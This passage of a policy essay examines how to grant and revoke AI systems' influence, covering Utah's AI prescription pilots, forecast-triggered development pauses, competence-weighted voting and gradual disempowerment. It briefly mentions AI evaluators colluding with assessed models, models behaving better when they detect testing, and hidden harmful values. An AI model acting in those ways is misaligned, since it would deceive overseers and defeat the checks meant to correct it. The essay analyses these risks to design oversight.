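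Successful appeals are a poor measure of how often the system is wrong. Even perfect reviewers would reverse only 10,000 of the million refusals. This would suggest an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 5%. Appeals also miss wrong approvals, because almost nobody appeals against a benefit they should not have received. The agency could estimate the error rate for refusals by having people investigate a random 2,000 of them. It would expect to find about 100 mistakes, which would put the rate between roughly 4% and 6%.

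The random sample measures how common mistakes are, but it might include only 20 seasonal workers, while appeals could bring in hundreds. The agency needs both the sample and the appeals, and its reviewers must record why they reversed each decision. If the agency gives the system more influence when few appeals succeed, it will have a reason to make appealing difficult. A falling number of reversals could mean that claimants have given up.

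## What rules could raise and lower an AI system's influence?

A rule for adjusting a system's influence needs a better measure than the number of successful appeals. It also has to specify who measures performance, what the system gains from a good result, where its influence stops and how someone can revoke it. Utah has tried to write such rules for AI systems that prescribe medicine.

### Staged autonomy in Utah

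In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

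Suppose physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions. If the system's true error rate is *e* and its mistakes are independent, the probability of a clean record over *n* cases is

$$P(\text{no mistakes})=(1-e)^n$$

A system with a 3% error rate has about a 4.8% chance of making no errors in 100 cases. By the usual 95% standard, 100 cases with no recorded errors therefore rule out error rates above about 3%, but a rate just below that is still plausible. If physicians notice only half of the mistakes, a true error rate near 6% is also plausible.

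Rare mistakes are harder to rule out. If one prescription in 1,000 causes serious harm, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients is seriously harmed. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 3,000 cases without serious harm. The short list of mild treatments probably protects patients from rare mistakes more than the early reviews do.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has longer stages. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. They check renewals for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy receives them, and then 5% to 10% of all renewals each month. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass marks. It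 also has no rule for returning the system to an earlier stage.

In April, state officials wrote in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before each new stage. This leaves them to decide what counts as consistent. Some discretion is sensible when the numbers are small, but a published standard for demotion would be easy to write. If Utah accepted an error rate of 2%, for example, it could restore full review whenever physicians found five or more mistakes in 100 cases. A system with a true error rate of 2% would fail this test by chance about 5% of the time, while one whose error rate had risen to 8% would fail 91% of the time. As with the graded capital charges for banks' risk models, an occasional false alarm would be tolerable because it would only add some review.

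The last stage makes a decline in accuracy harder to notice. Suppose Doctronic's system handles 1,000 renewals a month and an update raises its error rate to 2%. About 20 patients a month would get a wrong decision, but a 5% sample would contain no mistakes 36% of the time.

### Who can stop the pilot?

Doctronic collects most of the data on its own system and reports to the state every month. The state has since arranged for an outside party to validate the data, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. In early results, physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. That is a reasonable benchmark for a routine task, but physicians and the system could both tend to renew drugs that patients should stop taking. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according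 to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that they had learned of it only after it went live. Officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and noted that the board is only advisory. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it also runs the program and may want it to succeed. The board's members may want to protect their profession's work. An outside evaluator with the power to order a suspension would have less of a stake in the result.

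Officials have also made a smaller cut to the system's influence by removing one drug from its list. A regulator that can withdraw permission drug by drug can address a local problem without closing the whole program. Changing Nolla's safety protocol may be harder, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties, including the company, to sign any amendment. But the agreement lasts only 12 months, so Nolla's permission lapses unless someone extends it.

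A draft law that Utah published on November 24 would make temporary permission the rule for clinical AI that acts without meaningful review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Meaningful review would require a clinician to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient, with enough time and information to judge it and the authority to reject it. Checking outputs afterwards or checking only a sample would not count. By that definition, only the first of Nolla's three stages involves meaningful review.

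Liability can also raise a system's influence without anyone deciding that it should. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient who sued. The share rose to 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms. A doctor who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to follow even a mediocre system, unless the jurors will hear how often it is wrong.

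### Forecasts that trigger a pause

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes allowing AI forecasts to trigger a halt in the development of other AI systems. Abaluck argues that regulators may act too late if they wait for a model to demonstrate a dangerous capability. Under the proposal, a government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting systems, called evaluators, with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes.

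Each evaluator would forecast the probability of specific disasters if the developer carried on as planned. One of Abaluck's examples is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 without certain safeguards. If the probability passed a set limit, the developer would have to pause. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

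The evaluators would first have to prove their accuracy against human forecasters on related events that are common enough to score, such as model release dates and minor security incidents. Until then, superforecasters would supplement them. Abaluck wrote this in June 2026, a month before ForecastBench results showed AI systems roughly level with superforecasters. But those results cover ordinary questions, and AI's record is weaker on the conditional forecasts that Abaluck's proposal depends on.

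Abaluck doesn't specify the limit, except to say that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would require immediate action. A cost-benefit test could set a much lower limit for other disasters. If a pause costs $10 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. An evaluator that forecasts release dates well may still be unable to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. A pause would also make it impossible to score the forecast that prompted it.

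The method of combining forecasts also affects how often false alarms occur. Abaluck suggests the headline figure might be the highest of the forecasts for different disasters. Suppose an evaluator tracks ten disasters, and each forecast has a 5% chance of passing the limit in a given month through random error. If those errors are independent, the highest forecast will cause a false alarm in 40% of months. Taking the median of five evaluators' forecasts for each disaster first would cut this to about 1%, but only if the evaluators' errors were independent of each other.

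Abaluck wants the evaluators to have different origins and to be hidden from the developers, mainly to make it harder for the evaluators to collude with the models they assess. Different origins would also help reduce shared mistakes, although models from different companies still tend to make many of the same ones. Humans would conduct an audit during a pause, but the developer could resume only if the forecast fell. The evaluators would therefore control when the pause ends as well as when it starts, unless the law let an official overrule them.

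### A vote with a floor and a ceiling

*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) proposes a voting system that measures competence separately for each issue. Participants write multiple-choice questions about the issue and review one another's questions for relevance, accuracy and bias. Everyone then answers a short random selection of other people's questions. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer to a question with *q* options loses 1/(*q*−1) points, so guessing earns nothing on average. Nobody's score can fall below a small positive minimum.

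Suppose the test has ten questions with four options each, and the minimum score is 1. A perfect score is 10, while six right and four wrong earn 4.67. In the simplest version, voting weight is proportional to the score. An AI system with a perfect score could then outvote two people who each got six right, but not three. Nobody can have more than ten times anyone else's weight. Manfredi designed the voting scheme for people, but this limit would be useful for AI because it would still hold if the test overstated an AI system's competence.

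Manfredi also offers a version based on log-odds weights, with a small constant ε that keeps the weights finite:

$$w=\ln\left(\frac{s+\varepsilon}{1-s+\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here *s* is the score as a share of the maximum. Anyone with *s* below one half gets a negative weight, which undermines the purpose of the minimum score. The vote of the person with six right answers would count slightly against their own choice. An institution that wants everyone to keep some say should use the proportional version.

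Using a quiz to set an AI system's weight would be risky in either version. Language models are very good at multiple-choice questions, so a system might get the maximum weight on a forest closure because it knows a lot about forestry, even if it knows nothing about the villagers' walk for firewood. That maximum would also have to apply to all copies of a system together. The most useful part of Manfredi's design for AI may be that weights expire, so a system that did well on one issue has to take a new test on the next.

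### Influence only where it has helped

In *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (2022), the philosopher Adam Gibbons suggests another way to keep influence narrow. He responds to the worry about well-informed partisans by arguing that epistocrats could limit knowledgeable people's extra influence to areas where such influence has reliably improved outcomes. Requiring relevant qualifications for civil servants is one example, because we can compare how qualified and unqualified people have done the same job, but there is almost no such record for plural voting.

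Gibbons's standard concerns the results of giving someone influence, so it is stricter than a test of whether their judgments are accurate. The Swedish breast screening trial measured such results directly by comparing two ways of organizing screening. The trial supports using the same software in the same role, but not letting it choose cancer treatments. So far, the risk score in Dane County would fail the standard, because judges who saw it made no better decisions.

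The standard, applied strictly, would never let a system into a new area, because it would have no record there. An institution would need small, reversible trials to build that record. Utah's pilots could serve this purpose if the state compared patients' health with and without the AI. So far, the state has learned more about whether physicians agree with the system than about whether patients benefit.

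### Trust in a model's values

In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it expects to let its models do more independently as its trust in their values and behavior grows. It considers granting AI irrevocable, high-stakes power a much bigger step and wants to avoid it for now. It also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems, although Claude may express disagreement.

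Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values without detecting them. An accuracy test might never reveal those values. A system that forecasts loan defaults perfectly could still mislead the bank about something else, and a capable model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. The policy's weakness is that Anthropic decides how much trust its models deserve and can earn more from models that do more. The constitution gives outsiders no measurable standard for checking Anthropic's decision.

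| Design | What someone measures | Who measures it | What the system gains | Limit | How it loses influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla pilot | Quality of prescriptions | Physicians and state-approved auditors | Less review | Short list of treatments | Permission expires after 12 months |
| Abaluck's trigger | Forecasts of related events | An agency or its contractor | Power to start a pause | Specified disasters | No rule given |
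| Manfredi's votes | Knowledge of each issue | The other participants | More voting weight | Maximum weight | Weight expires after each vote |
| Gibbons's areas | Whether outcomes improve | Not specified | A role in one area | That area | No rule given |
| Anthropic's policy | Values and behavior | Anthropic | More independent action | No irrevocable high-stakes power for now | Anthropic can restrict or retrain the model |

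People who design these rules have mostly given more thought to how AI systems gain influence than to how they lose it. The simplest remedy is to make a system's influence expire, so that those who want to keep it must argue for it again, instead of critics having to show that the system has failed.

### Can sensible handovers add up to a loss of control?

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society through many small handovers, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, they have less reason to do what people want. Competition pushes them to keep handing over work, because a company that insists on slower human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't.

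These changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that favor it, and a government that gets its revenue from those companies depends less on its citizens. Each handover might pass every test in the table. For example, a town could let an AI system decide building permits because the system is accurate and the town can cancel the contract. But if every other town did the same, colleges might stop training permit officers, and the town would have nobody to hire if it changed its mind.

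One objection is that people could use AI to protect their influence. A system that reliably served its user could warn a citizen that a new law would weaken voters' power, and help organize opposition. This would help people who don't know about the risk, but it would do less about competition, because a company that knows a handover to AI is bad for society may still make it if its rivals will. Governments have solved problems like this by, for example, limiting working hours for every company at once, so the outcome may depend on whether they act while they still need their citizens.

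Another objection is that people can have power without being economically useful. Retired people vote, own property and often do well in democracies. Oil-rich dictatorships that need little tax from their citizens are evidence against this, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remained one. The danger therefore seems greater where institutions are weak before the handovers begin.

The argument is also hard to test, because nobody knows how many handovers would be too many. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people keep over the economy, culture and government. A public register would be a modest start, because each agency can otherwise see only its own small share of the handovers. It would list which decisions agencies have given to AI, how often people change the outcomes, and whether the agencies could still do the work themselves.

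### Keeping a way back

A right to cancel is of little use if nobody else can do the work. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year at an hour each, which takes about 60 officials. It hands the work to an AI system and keeps five officials, who could handle about 8,000 claims a year. If it then has to switch the system off and needs six months to hire and train replacements, about 46,000 claims will pile up. Managers who foresee this may keep a failing system running.

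Staff can lose skills even if they stay in their jobs, as may have happened to the doctors in the colonoscopy study. A hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without AI, just as airlines have pilots practice flying manually. Utah's draft law would help by barring hospitals from requiring staff to use an AI tool as a condition of employment.

Dependence on a supplier creates a similar problem. If only one company can run the system, that company can raise its prices, withdraw a version the agency has tested, or replace it with one that has no track record. The agency should have the right to refuse any update it has not yet tested, and to keep the records it would need to move to another supplier. Utah's draft would also require hospitals to record which version of each tool they are running and who may overrule the tool.

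The agency also needs to keep having officials decide some claims without the system, or it will eventually have no recent human decisions to compare the system's with. Suppose officials are right 90% of the time and the system 92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the agency would need officials alone to decide about 3,200 randomly chosen claims and the system to decide as many. Investigators would then have to establish which decisions were correct. If the system is that much better, giving those claims to officials would cause about 64 extra mistakes a year. If an update cut the system's accuracy to 85% and nobody noticed, the drop would cause nearly 7,000 a year.

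The agency could also run the system on the officials' claims without showing them the results. It could then compare the two on the same claims and see whether the system still adds anything. But 3,200 claims would give only about two officials enough work to keep up their skills. An agency that wants its officials to be able to take over again may have to leave them more claims than it needs to measure accuracy.
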